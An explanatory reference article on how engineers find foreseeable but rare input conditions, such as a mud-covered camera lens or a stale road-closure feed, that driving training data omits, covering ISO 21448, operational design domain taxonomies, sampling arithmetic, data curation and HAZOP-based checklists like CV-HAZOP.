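# How engineers find foreseeable but rare input conditions that training data omits

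## What are foreseeable but rare input conditions, and why does training data miss them?

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from recorded examples and can fail when its input stops resembling them. Some conditions that alter the input are familiar but missing from the recordings, such as low sun, a dirty lens, a flooded lane, or a data feed that has stopped updating. Safety engineers have methods for listing such conditions in advance and checking whether training data and tests include them. These methods are most developed in automated driving, where most of the vocabulary comes from.

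The running example is a slow driverless shuttle in a town centre. It has a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and a wireless feed of road closures. Neural networks trained on recordings of earlier drives turn these inputs into steering and braking commands. One morning, a passing lorry throws mud over half of the camera's lens. The camera keeps sending images at the usual rate, but half of each image is brown. On another day, the server that publishes the closures hangs. The shuttle keeps using the last list it received, now an hour old, and turns into a street that workers closed forty minutes ago. The company that runs the shuttle could foresee both events, yet its recordings may include neither.

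### Foreseeable, rare, unknown

An input condition, or "condition" for short, is a state of the world (such as fog), the sensors (such as mud on the lens) or the data feeds that changes what a learned system receives. A condition is foreseeable if someone could name it from physics, records or expertise before encountering it on the road. It is rare if ordinary data collection may well finish without recording a single example. Rarity therefore depends on who collects the data and where. For example, snow is rare in recordings from Singapore.

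Widely used systems do fail in foreseeable conditions. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, that involved Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. It was concerned about glare and airborne obscurants, and said the system had failed to detect "common roadway conditions". NHTSA is still investigating and has requested details of Tesla's design strategies and testing (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). It has made no finding about training data, so the crashes are evidence that familiar conditions can be dangerous, but their cause has not been established.

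Conditions that nobody could have named are a separate problem, because desk work cannot identify them and a team can at best estimate how many remain. Deliberate attacks are also a separate problem, because an attacker picks the input that does the most harm, however rare it is in ordinary driving. The central standard in this field, the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 21448 for road vehicles (ISO, 2022), leaves cybersecurity threats to ISO/SAE 21434. An attack and an accidental failure may still produce inputs that look the same. For example, a jammed feed and a crashed server both leave the shuttle with an old list.

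### The ISO 21448 grid

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, meaning descriptions of how a traffic situation unfolds over time, by whether the team knows of them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the numbering of the four resulting areas. The shuttle examples here are illustrative.

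| | Known to the team | Unknown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: light rain that the shuttle handles well | Area 4: an unlisted situation that would do no harm |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a half-soiled lens, once the team has listed it | Area 3: an hour-old closure list, if nobody has thought of it |

Engineers evaluate and reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. They use analysis and testing to find unknown scenarios, then make the known hazardous scenarios less dangerous by changing the design or restricting where and when the vehicle may operate.

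"Known" here means known to the team on a given date, while foreseeability is a property of the condition itself. The stale closure list can therefore move from area 3 to area 2 when the team identifies it, even though it was just as foreseeable before. The grid also doesn't show what the training data contain. A team may have listed "half-soiled lens" as a hazard and still have no images taken through one.

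*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which engineers intend a system to work, from the smaller region within it that the trained model represents adequately. Its example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside the ODD. A rare sign falls inside the ODD but outside the region the model has learned, because engineers gathered too few training images of it. The soiled lens and the stale feed also fall between these two boundaries, provided that the operator expects the shuttle to cope with them.

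### A broken part or a shortcoming

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. It assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended, which does not hold for systems that rely on sensing. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, argues that as automation removes the human driver, who used to catch errors, difficult environmental conditions can cause failures that an analysis of faulty parts will not find.

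ISO 21448 starts from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings that can contribute to harm even though no component has broken. ISO distinguishes shortcomings of specification, such as omitting an uncommon road sign, from shortcomings of performance, such as a sensor's limited range. A shortcoming stays dormant until a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate classification is the insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

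ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary that this vehicle-testing standards association wrote while the standard was still a draft, places a damaged camera sensor outside ISO 21448 and functional insufficiencies inside it. The half-soiled lens is harder to classify. Nothing in the camera has failed, so the mud looks like a triggering condition and the network's inability to find pedestrians behind it looks like a performance insufficiency. But if the mud stayed on because the lens washer's pump had failed, a broken component is involved and ISO 26262 applies. If grit in the mud has scratched the glass, the lens itself is damaged. And if mud covers the whole lens, the camera is as useless as a broken one, even with no electrical fault.

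The standards allow for this overlap. ISO assigns the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, to both documents, and acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults. It uses a sensor blocked by ice as an example in its definition of fallback, which is the response to either a failure or a detected insufficiency. Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images under system faults, though dirt on a working camera can cause the same blur.

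A half-soiled lens can produce identical pixels whether the washer pump failed (a fault) or the design never included one (an insufficiency), so the distinction hardly affects the network. But a company that assigns faults to one department and insufficiencies to another can easily leave the half-soiled lens off both lists. It is safer to list the state of the input first and determine its cause afterwards.

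### Sampling

The simplest reason training data misses a rare condition is chance. Suppose a half-soiled lens occurs on 1 drive in 1,000 and the team records 500 independent drives. Each drive has a 0.999 probability of not including the condition, so the probability that none of them includes it is 0.999^500, or about 61%. In general, a condition with probability p per drive is absent from n independent drives with probability (1 − p)^n.

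Collecting more data helps slowly. If mud appears on 1 drive in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 drives to have a 95% chance of recording at least one muddy drive. One example is not much to learn from, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 15,700 drives. Combinations of conditions are much rarer. If a stale feed also occurs on 1 drive in 1,000, independently of the mud, the two coincide on one drive in a million, and there is a 99.95% chance that 500 drives will include no example of both.

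A dataset can contain millions of images and still offer few chances to catch a rare condition. At ten images a second, 500 drives of twenty minutes each yield six million images but at most 500 such chances, because the images from one drive share a lens, a street and an afternoon's weather. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a raw collection of 1,218,990 images from five cameras. At ten images per camera per second, that is less than seven hours of recording. The researchers judged images a tenth of a second apart to be nearly identical and kept two per second. This thinning removes duplicates, but the remaining images still come from the same few hours.

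Drives are often not independent, because drives on the same day share that day's weather. If the team makes its 500 drives on 50 days, and a condition that lasts all day occurs on 1 day in 1,000, the chance of missing it is about 95%, compared with 61% if the drives were independent.

### Selection

The arithmetic above holds only if the recorded drives are representative of future drives. But the people who choose when and where to record tend to avoid difficult conditions. Hodge and colleagues name this sampling bias as a cause of mismatch between training data and operating conditions, and note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

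The avoidance of floods is well documented, although its effect on data is not. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026, detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted operation the same day at times and places with an elevated risk of such flooding, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports that in May the company paused service in Texas ahead of forecast storms, after a downpour in Atlanta had left one of its cars stuck. Waymo paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area twice in November, first during heavy rain on November 18, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026), and again five days later ahead of storms and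 unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

Keeping the cars off flooded roads protects people, but it also means the fleet will record few floods during normal service. Waymo has not disclosed how much this reduces its training data, and it could make up the loss with staged tests or simulation. The April car recognised the water but responded to it wrongly.

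Where data is collected, and with what equipment, also affects which conditions it includes. *nuScenes*, a widely used driving data set, has some rain because part of it comes from Singapore, according to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). Data sets devoted to bad conditions are fairly recent. In *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues presented their 7,000 winter frames as the first of their kind for autonomous vehicles. Even these data sets cover weather more than the state of the sensor. In the 2021 survey's table, the bad-weather sets ACDC and DENSE both include rain, fog, snow and night, but neither includes strong light or sensor contamination.

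A crew that wipes the lens before every recording session also keeps images from soiled lenses out of the data. Similarly, researchers collecting rainy street scenes for *RaidaR* (2021) built a small box around their roof camera to stop drops from covering the lens too quickly. This was a reasonable way to get usable pictures of rain, but a shuttle camera without such a box will capture rain differently.

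### Curation

Some conditions are recorded but removed before training. After the drives for *RaidaR*, the researchers manually removed rainy images that droplets heavily blocked and sunny images with massive over-exposure, leaving 58,542 rainy images and 18,895 sunny ones. A team that trained on this set would have plenty of rainy images but almost no examples of a lens heavily blocked by droplets.

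Discarding faulty recordings is common and usually has a good reason. The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which recorded how people drive with automation, dropped a whole trip if a camera had come unplugged. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) describes a driving world model, a network that generates simulated driving video. Its pipeline discards sequences with dropped frames, exposure failures or jumps in time so that the model does not learn sensor artefacts as if they were events on the road. As a result, such a simulator will probably not produce those artefacts unless engineers add them on purpose, so tests run in it would have the same gap as the training data.

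Cleaning a data feed can remove rare conditions from it. *A Review on Trajectory Datasets on Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2024) describes a procedure that fills gaps in location data by linear interpolation, then removes outliers and unstable periods. This does little damage to a study of driving behaviour, but in training data for a live system it would hide the gaps and unstable data that the system has to handle. Interpolation also uses the first value after a gap, which a vehicle doesn't have while the gap lasts. The shuttle with the hour-old closure list, for example, has not yet received the next update.

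Researchers can keep a recording of a rare condition but leave that condition out of its description. During the last of four winter sessions for the *Brno Urban Dataset* (2021), freezing rain covered the sensors and almost completely blocked every camera's view within minutes. The researchers published the session as a good example of harsh conditions, but their overview table describes it as "night" and "soft rain", so a search of that table for blocked lenses would miss it.

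### The shuttle's six attributes

Deleted images and drives that never took place leave no trace in the remaining data, so a team cannot find these gaps by studying that data alone. It needs to compare its data with a list of conditions from another source. For the shuttle, the list describes conditions by six attributes, each with three possible values.

| Attribute | Values | Effect on the input |
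|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | none, rain, snow | Drops and flakes hide parts of the image and scatter laser pulses |
| Airborne particles | none, fog, dust | Distant objects lose contrast; the lidar registers the air itself |
| Light | day, low sun, night | Glare washes out the image; darkness makes it noisy |
| Road surface | dry, wet, flooded | Wet roads reflect lights; standing water covers markings and kerbs |
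| Lens | clean, partly soiled, blocked | Part or all of the camera image disappears |
| Closure feed | fresh, stale, absent | The closures are out of date, or there are none |

The muddy morning differs from an ordinary day only in the fifth row of the table, and the hung server only in the sixth. The table's values allow 3^6 = 729 combinations, though some, such as snowfall on a dry road, will hardly ever occur. The operator writes a small ODD by stating which of these combinations the shuttle must handle. A scenario catalogue is an organised collection of scenarios from which a team draws its tests. Its scenarios add events in time, such as a cyclist crossing in front of the shuttle. Coverage is the share of a defined set of items that a data set or test suite exercises. For example, recordings that contain 12 of the table's 18 values cover 67% of them.

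## How does an operational design domain specification list conditions?

Standards bodies publish taxonomies, tree-shaped lists of attributes, that an operator can use to build a table like the shuttle's. The operator works through the tree and states which values the vehicle must handle. The idea of an ODD comes from J3016, the document in which the engineers' association SAE International defines levels of driving automation. J3016 defines an ODD as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". It gives environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples, but provides no list to work through.

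*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) supplied such a list for the UK, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) published it as PAS 1883. It applies to vehicles at SAE levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves within an ODD. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so it would need no such list. PAS 1883 informed an international standard, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which added rules for writing ODD statements. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the current edition of PAS 1883 is a guide to implementing ISO 34503 and omits the parts that ISO 34503 has superseded.

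ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the vehicle will be deployed, and the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around it right now. Suppose the shuttle's ODD excludes floods, but the town centre floods every few years and there is water in the underpass this morning. The flood belongs to the target domain and this morning's current domain, but not to the ODD. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in a real environment, so it calls for an objective ODD boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle is outside it.

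### Down the tree to a flooded road

Both taxonomies have three main branches. Scenery consists of things with a fixed location, including traffic lights and bridges that open for ships. Environmental conditions are weather, light, airborne particles and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

PAS 1883 lists conditions in a hierarchy, with flooding at the lowest level under scenery, then drivable area, then surface. The same list includes ice, mirage, snow, standing water, a wet road, and contamination such as leaves, oil or mud. Khastgir distinguishes standing water, which collects in a dip, from flooding, where more water arrives than the drains can carry away. Neither entry specifies a depth, so the operator has to choose one.

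Other leaves have units, such as rain, whose suggested bands run from light (under 2.5 mm/h) to cloudburst (over 100 mm/h). Rain can change within seconds and tens of metres, so the writer must also state the time and area over which the figure is averaged. Particulates include fog, dust, smoke and volcanic ash. For fog, Khastgir suggests the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam from a standard lamp loses 95% of its light. Khastgir warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at wavelengths humans can see. The measure therefore suits cameras better than most lidars, which use infrared light. Low sun has no leaf of its own, so an operator has to specify it by combining the sun's elevation, its position relative to the vehicle, and the cloud cover.

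The table compares the shuttle's six attributes with the 2020 taxonomy.

| Shuttle attribute | Nearest entry in PAS 1883:2020 | What the operator must add |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | Rainfall in mm/h; snowfall by visibility | Limits |
| Airborne particles | Five types of particulates | Limits for each sensor |
| Light | Sun elevation and position, cloud, night | The combination that produces glare |
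| Road surface | Wet, standing water, flooded and others | Depth |
| Lens | None | The whole attribute |
| Closure feed | Vehicle-to-infrastructure communication | The age of the data |

### Lens state and data age

Khastgir does not list the condition of the lens, though a few passages relate to it. The mud listed under "surface contamination" refers to mud on the road. According to a note on snowfall, the rate at which snow builds up on surfaces may matter more than the rate at which it falls. In another note, Khastgir suggests that operators could describe a vehicle's reduced capability after an internal fault. PAS 1883 requires the driving system to monitor itself, but has no attribute for recording that a sensor is dirty, misaligned or failing.

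ISO covers aspects internal to the vehicle in an informative (non-binding) annex, under the name "operational design conditions". The separation makes some sense, because ISO defines the current operational domain as the conditions in the vehicle's immediate vicinity, and mud on the lens is on the vehicle itself. A team may add an attribute to the taxonomy if it justifies the addition and gives an objective way to measure it. Adding "lens" would be easy, but someone has to think of it first, and a taxonomy is supposed to spare people from relying on that. The extensions listed in the scope of BSI's revised guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, concern vehicle types and vulnerable road users.

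An ODD specification covers the closure feed a little better. Connectivity has its own entries for the type of link, and Khastgir suggests signal strength and interference as further detail. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), on remotely operated vehicles, also treats the connection as one component of the ODD. But when the shuttle's closure server hangs, the mobile link still works and the signal is still strong, so every connectivity attribute has a normal value while the list of closures is an hour old. Khastgir's commentary calls data quality and latency essential for systems that depend on outside signals, but neither became an attribute. Adding latency alone would not be enough, since a message can arrive within milliseconds and contain old information.

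### Statements and defaults

Once the operator has a list of attributes, each statement in the specification includes a value, excludes it, or includes it on a condition. In ISO's example of a condition, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. An ODD can also limit duration, for instance by allowing only two minutes of driving in heavy rain.

A short ODD statement can include more than its writer intended. Under ISO's rules, an operator who includes an attribute also includes everything below it in the tree. "Rain: yes" therefore means the shuttle must handle cloudbursts, and an operator whose vehicle can only handle light rain must specify light rain. Naming a zone also includes everything inside it that the operator does not explicitly exclude, so if the shuttle's ODD names the town centre, it includes the underpass that floods unless the operator excludes it.

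Omissions are harder to interpret. Khastgir gives an example, first as a checklist and then as text, from the Capri project's off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The checklist rules out icy and flooded surfaces, and permits snow and standing water only in small depths. The text permits snow and standing water with no depth limit and doesn't mention ice or flooding. Neither version mentions fog, so readers can't tell from them whether the vehicle was allowed to run in it, although these are illustrations and may not be the trial's full ODD.

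A restrictive ODD specification lists the conditions the operator allows and excludes all others, while a permissive one lists the conditions the operator excludes and allows all others. ASAM's concept paper for its OpenODD format recommends a restrictive default overall but allows a mixture of inclusions and exclusions in individual statements. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), OpenODD lets the writer choose the mode for the whole ODD or for single attributes. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) leaves out permissive definitions for now, on the grounds that templates with default values can achieve much the same effect.

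Here is a short restrictive ODD for the shuttle, with illustrative limits.

| Attribute | Included | Included on a condition | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | none | rain, up to 7.6 mm/h averaged over one minute | snow |
| Airborne particles | none | fog, if the optical range is at least 100 m | dust |
| Light | day, night | low sun, if the lens is clean | |
| Road surface | dry, wet | | flooded |
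| Lens | clean | partly soiled, at up to 8 km/h | blocked |
| Closure feed | fresh | stale, to finish the current trip only | absent |

Ignoring the finer limits, this ODD includes 80 of the 729 combinations. Suppose the writer leaves out the lens, omitting both its row and the condition on low sun. A restrictive default then allows no state of the lens. Since a lens is always in some state, the ODD contains no combinations and the shuttle can never set off, so someone will notice the mistake on the first day. With a permissive default, the ODD grows to 144 combinations, 48 of them with a blocked lens, and the shuttle drives as usual until one of those 48 occurs.

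The default gives less protection if the taxonomy omits the lens. Software that compares current conditions with the ODD then has only five attributes to check, and it would accept the muddy morning under either default. ASAM quotes an argument from MUSICC, a scenario-catalogue project, that a restrictive ODD at least makes clear that such a condition is outside it. This would help an investigator after a crash more than it would help the shuttle avoid one.

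### A format that software can read

OpenODD 1.0.0, a standard released in April 2025, consists of a data model and instructions for writing ODDs in several formats, including YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), spreadsheets and the OpenSCENARIO language for test scenarios (ASAM, 2025). A tool can translate an ODD from one format to another. In a draft notation from the concept paper, "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain" means that a motorway is suitable only in dry weather. Every situation must be either definitely inside or definitely outside the ODD.

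Software can then compare two specifications. In ASAM's example, a city describes the conditions vehicles must expect on its streets, and a manufacturer describes the conditions its vehicle can handle. The comparison shows that the city has fog, snow, cyclists and dense traffic, none of which the vehicle is designed for, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there. The same kind of comparison can sort recordings and tests by whether they fall inside the ODD, a first step towards measuring how much of the ODD the data covers.

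ASAM acknowledges that a tool can check whether the writer has dealt with every attribute in the taxonomy, but that no taxonomy can be exhaustive. OpenODD would therefore reveal the shuttle's missing lens row only if the taxonomy included "lens".

### Knowing which side of the boundary the vehicle is on

An ODD is of little use on the road if the vehicle cannot detect whether it is inside the ODD. ISO 34503 excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes from its scope, but it requires operators to define the attributes so that the system can detect whether it is still within them. It also calls for monitoring to predict an exit early enough to act. The standard does not specify which sensor to use or how accurate it must be.

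The shuttle's ODD sets a rain limit of 7.6 mm/h averaged over a minute, but the shuttle has no rain gauge, and a weather station across town may record no rain during a local downpour. The operator could fit a rain sensor, estimate rain from lidar returns, or choose a limit that the existing sensors can measure. The flood limit is considerably harder to check because water depth has to be estimated from the front of a moving vehicle.

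### A domain for the learned component

The road standards define an ODD for a whole driving system. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the concept to any AI-based system and to the learned component inside it. EASA describes this domain with ranges and distributions of parameters. Because a learned component receives its input from the sensors, its parameters can include image blur or the age of a message as well as rainfall. Such parameters would accommodate the two shuttle attributes that the road taxonomies miss.

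A distribution shows gaps in the data that a range doesn't. If a data set contains 10,000 dry drives and a single drive at 7.5 mm/h of rain, its rainfall values span nearly all of the shuttle's permitted range, but it has no drives between 0 and 7.5 mm/h.

Christensen and colleagues argue that experts can often state the range of one parameter but struggle to say how several depend on each other, especially when weather is involved. Their method instead derives the operational design domain from recordings. Each record becomes a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, such as rainfall and speed. The method first groups records that are too close together for the instruments to distinguish, and keeps one real record from each group. A thousand near-identical drives therefore affect the result no more than one drive does, which helps keep rare conditions from being outweighed by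 common ones.

Each remaining point then receives a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. In one dimension it is exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance from the point and w is a width that the method sets from the spacing of neighbouring points. The method combines these values into an overall affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

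Suppose the shuttle has records at 2 and 4 mm/h of rain, and both functions have a width of 1. At 3 mm/h, each function contributes 0.61, and the affinity is 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85. At 7 mm/h, the affinity is about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD would include 3 mm/h and exclude 7 mm/h, though neither appears in the data.

The team sets the real threshold using held-back records and a limit on how many valid conditions it will accept excluding by mistake. If a condition the team has marked as outside the ODD still scores too high, the method shrinks the function that contributes most to the score and repeats until no such condition scores too high. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process ends and that, under stated assumptions, the resulting region converges in volume. They validated the method on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case.

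An ODD built from recorded drives is closer to a record of the conditions vehicles have encountered than to a statement of what the system ought to handle. If the team logs lens state and no recorded drive had a muddy lens, a drive with a muddy lens falls outside the ODD, which is a useful warning. If the team doesn't log lens state, drives with muddy and clean lenses in the same weather look identical in the data. Someone also has to decide which records belong in the ODD, because a recording from a flooded street shows only that a vehicle was there, not whether it should have been.

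Christensen and colleagues discard frequencies when they draw the boundary, but Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, treats them as central. He starts with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4, the accuracy is 90.7%. If the developer had promised 90%, the classifier would fail the second test only because of the mix of animals the tester chose.

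Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to the ODD. The modeller first lists the entities and attributes, as in an ordinary taxonomy, and then gives the overall frequency of each value, such as how often it rains. The modeller then writes the dependencies as logical rules or functions, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm turns these inputs into a full joint distribution, so the modeller doesn't have to fill in a huge table of conditional probabilities by hand. Testers can use the distribution to draw representative test cases, calculate how many they need for a given quality target, reweight old test results, and check whether training data is balanced. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation.

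However, representative tests are poor at finding failures in rare conditions. If 299 representative tests produce no failures, that is enough to reject an error rate of 1% or more at the 5% significance level. But if the shuttle's closure feed is stale on 1 drive in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of those tests includes a stale feed, so the shuttle could pass even if it fails every time the feed is stale. A team can address this by running a separate batch of tests with stale feeds, reporting the result separately, and giving it a weight of 0.001 in the overall score. The team then needs a reliable estimate of how often the feed is stale, which is hard to get because records rarely contain such conditions.

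### The flood recall and the narrower ODD

Engineers would not have needed any of these methods to name the condition behind Waymo's flood recall. The British taxonomy has included flooded roads since 2020, and the car in the April incident detected the water. According to the recall report on NHTSA's website, a vehicle on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable, which can lead to a loss of control. The report gives no cause, so the fault could be in the training data, a water-depth threshold, or a planning rule.

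Listing a condition and detecting it do not determine how the vehicle will respond. An ODD can exclude flooded roads and a perception network can label the water correctly, yet the planner may only slow the vehicle from 40 mph to 25 mph. For each excluded condition, an operator needs to specify both a boundary and a response, then test the response. ISO recommends tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it.

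On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that narrowed the permitted operating conditions through weather-related controls and map changes. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on May 6.

This was a sensible first step because Waymo owns the cars and could apply the change to all of them within a day, without collecting data or retraining anything. It reduced encounters with deep water while engineers worked on the response. The approach also suits floods, because forecasts cover rain and maps show low-lying roads.

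Forecasts cover whole districts over several hours, so they may miss a flood confined to one dip in a street. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that, before the first of Waymo's November pauses, several of its cars could not get through flooded streets in the city and caused traffic jams. The April restrictions concerned higher-speed roads and may not have applied to those streets. Pausing before a storm arrives, as Waymo did the second time, is safer but stops all service, even on streets that stay dry.

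Regulators can also narrow an ODD, though usually less precisely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then recalled robotaxis that had driven into closed freeway lanes, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Excluding a whole road type keeps cars out of its open lanes as well as its closed ones.

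Narrowing the ODD works least well for the shuttle's other two problems, mud thrown onto the camera by a lorry and a server that hangs, because operators can't predict either from a forecast or a map. Both can happen in the middle of a permitted trip, with passengers on board. Even if the ODD excludes a blocked lens, the shuttle must still detect the blockage and respond safely, perhaps in the middle of a junction with half its view gone.

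## How do hazard analysts find conditions that no data set has recorded?

The British taxonomy has no entry for a muddy lens. Hazard analysts can identify conditions that appear in neither a taxonomy nor a recording because they start from the system instead of a list. They take each part in turn and ask how it could differ from what its designers assumed. One widely used method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry.

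### Guide words

In a HAZOP, analysts divide the system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "part of", to every parameter. For each combination, they write down what the deviation could mean, its consequence for the system, and the hazard that could follow. Some combinations make no sense, and others have several meanings.

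Here are three illustrative entries for the shuttle's camera.

| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens: transparency | part of | Mud covers half of the glass | Half of each image is brown | The network misses a pedestrian on the covered side |
| Bracket: direction | other than | A car-wash brush has turned the camera by a few degrees | Everything in the image is shifted sideways | The shuttle steers too close to the kerb |
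| Traffic light: brightness | temporal periodic | The lamp flickers faster than people can see | A short exposure catches the lamp while it is dark | The network treats a red light as switched off |

The shuttle's operator already knew about the mud, but the turned bracket and the flickering lamp are new and fit none of the six attributes in the operator's table. The operator could now add "camera alignment" and "lamp flicker" as attributes and search the recordings for both.

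This thoroughness takes time. Ten parameters and 17 guide words make 170 combinations, which would take a group about 14 hours at five minutes each.

### CV-HAZOP

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues published the first extensive HAZOP of computer vision, *CV-HAZOP*. They wanted a checklist for vision systems in general, so they modelled how information travels from the scene to the software. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and reaches the camera directly or after bouncing off one or more objects. The camera's optics and electronics turn the light into digital data, which an algorithm interprets.

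Information can be lost at any point on this path. The team assigned each loss to the place where it first occurs, so they assigned fog to the medium even though its effect appears in the algorithm's output. They call anything that can reduce the quality of that output a "visual hazard". Most of their hazards are therefore what this reference calls input conditions.

The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The analysts described these with 52 parameters. Those for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The analysts used the seven standard guide words ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than") and added ten for deviations in space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower".

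This gave 884 combinations. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts spent a year on the analysis. At least three people covered each location, and they kept a combination if any of them found a sensible meaning for it. The analysis produced 947 entries. In one entry, "less" applied to the electronics' exposure means a shorter exposure than expected, so the sensor captures less light and the algorithm can no longer match details between images.

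### The audit of stereo test sets

Zendel and colleagues then used the checklist to audit test data for stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between the images from two cameras. Six experts went through the checklist's 947 entries and judged 552 irrelevant to the task. For another 106, they could not tell from the images alone whether the hazard was present. They looked for at least one example of each of the remaining 289 in three popular test sets.

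| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three data sets. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, plain surfaces, or one object hiding another.

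A missing hazard matters only if it makes the task harder. To test whether the hazards did, the team outlined them in the images and ran six stereo algorithms, none of them a trained neural network. They counted a pixel as wrong if the algorithm's match was off by more than two pixels. For every algorithm on every test set, the error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as across whole images. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. In a later test by the same group, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for five of the six algorithms.

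The results for KITTI are the least reliable. Its reference distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials interfere with the scanner too. Only 37% of the pixels inside KITTI's outlines had a reference distance. A team that collects images of difficult conditions may therefore have no trustworthy reference data to score results against.

The experiment also had no comparison group of experts who marked difficult areas without the checklist. The results show that the marked areas are hard for the algorithms, but experts might have picked many of the same areas unaided.

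### A stricter checklist and a test set built from it

Generic entries proved hard to use because in 2015 each analyst had to decide what an entry meant for stereo vision, and analysts could read the same entry quite differently. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) revised the method to give each relevant entry one agreed description of what an image must show. For example, "Medium, less transparency" became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance. The team cut about 750 generic entries to 350 in a first pass, then to 117 by removing duplicates and extreme cases.

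At least two people then checked each of the selected test sets, which now included animated films and computer-generated scenes. They found 48 of the 117 hazards in at least one set and 50 in none. The other 19 were apparently hazards the analysts disagreed about, or whose examples were too small or lacked reference data. Images with hazards were concentrated among those where the stereo algorithms, now including a neural network, made the most errors.

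*Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reprints the list of missing hazards, which includes a lens with dried mud that puts part of the image out of focus, a cracked lens, and a pair of cameras with different patterns of dirt. The shuttle's muddy lens was therefore on a published list of gaps by 2017. Each entry also roughly specifies new test data, because it describes a picture that someone needs to take.

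The same group took up that work in 2018 with *WildDash*. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues collected dashcam videos from around the world, many from YouTube, and picked frames that contained hazards. The task was semantic segmentation, in which software assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or car. They grouped the hazards into ten clusters because they had too few images to test each hazard separately and often could not tell what had caused an effect. Blur, for example, may come from motion or poor focus. One cluster, "windscreen", contains smudges, raindrops and reflections of the car's interior.

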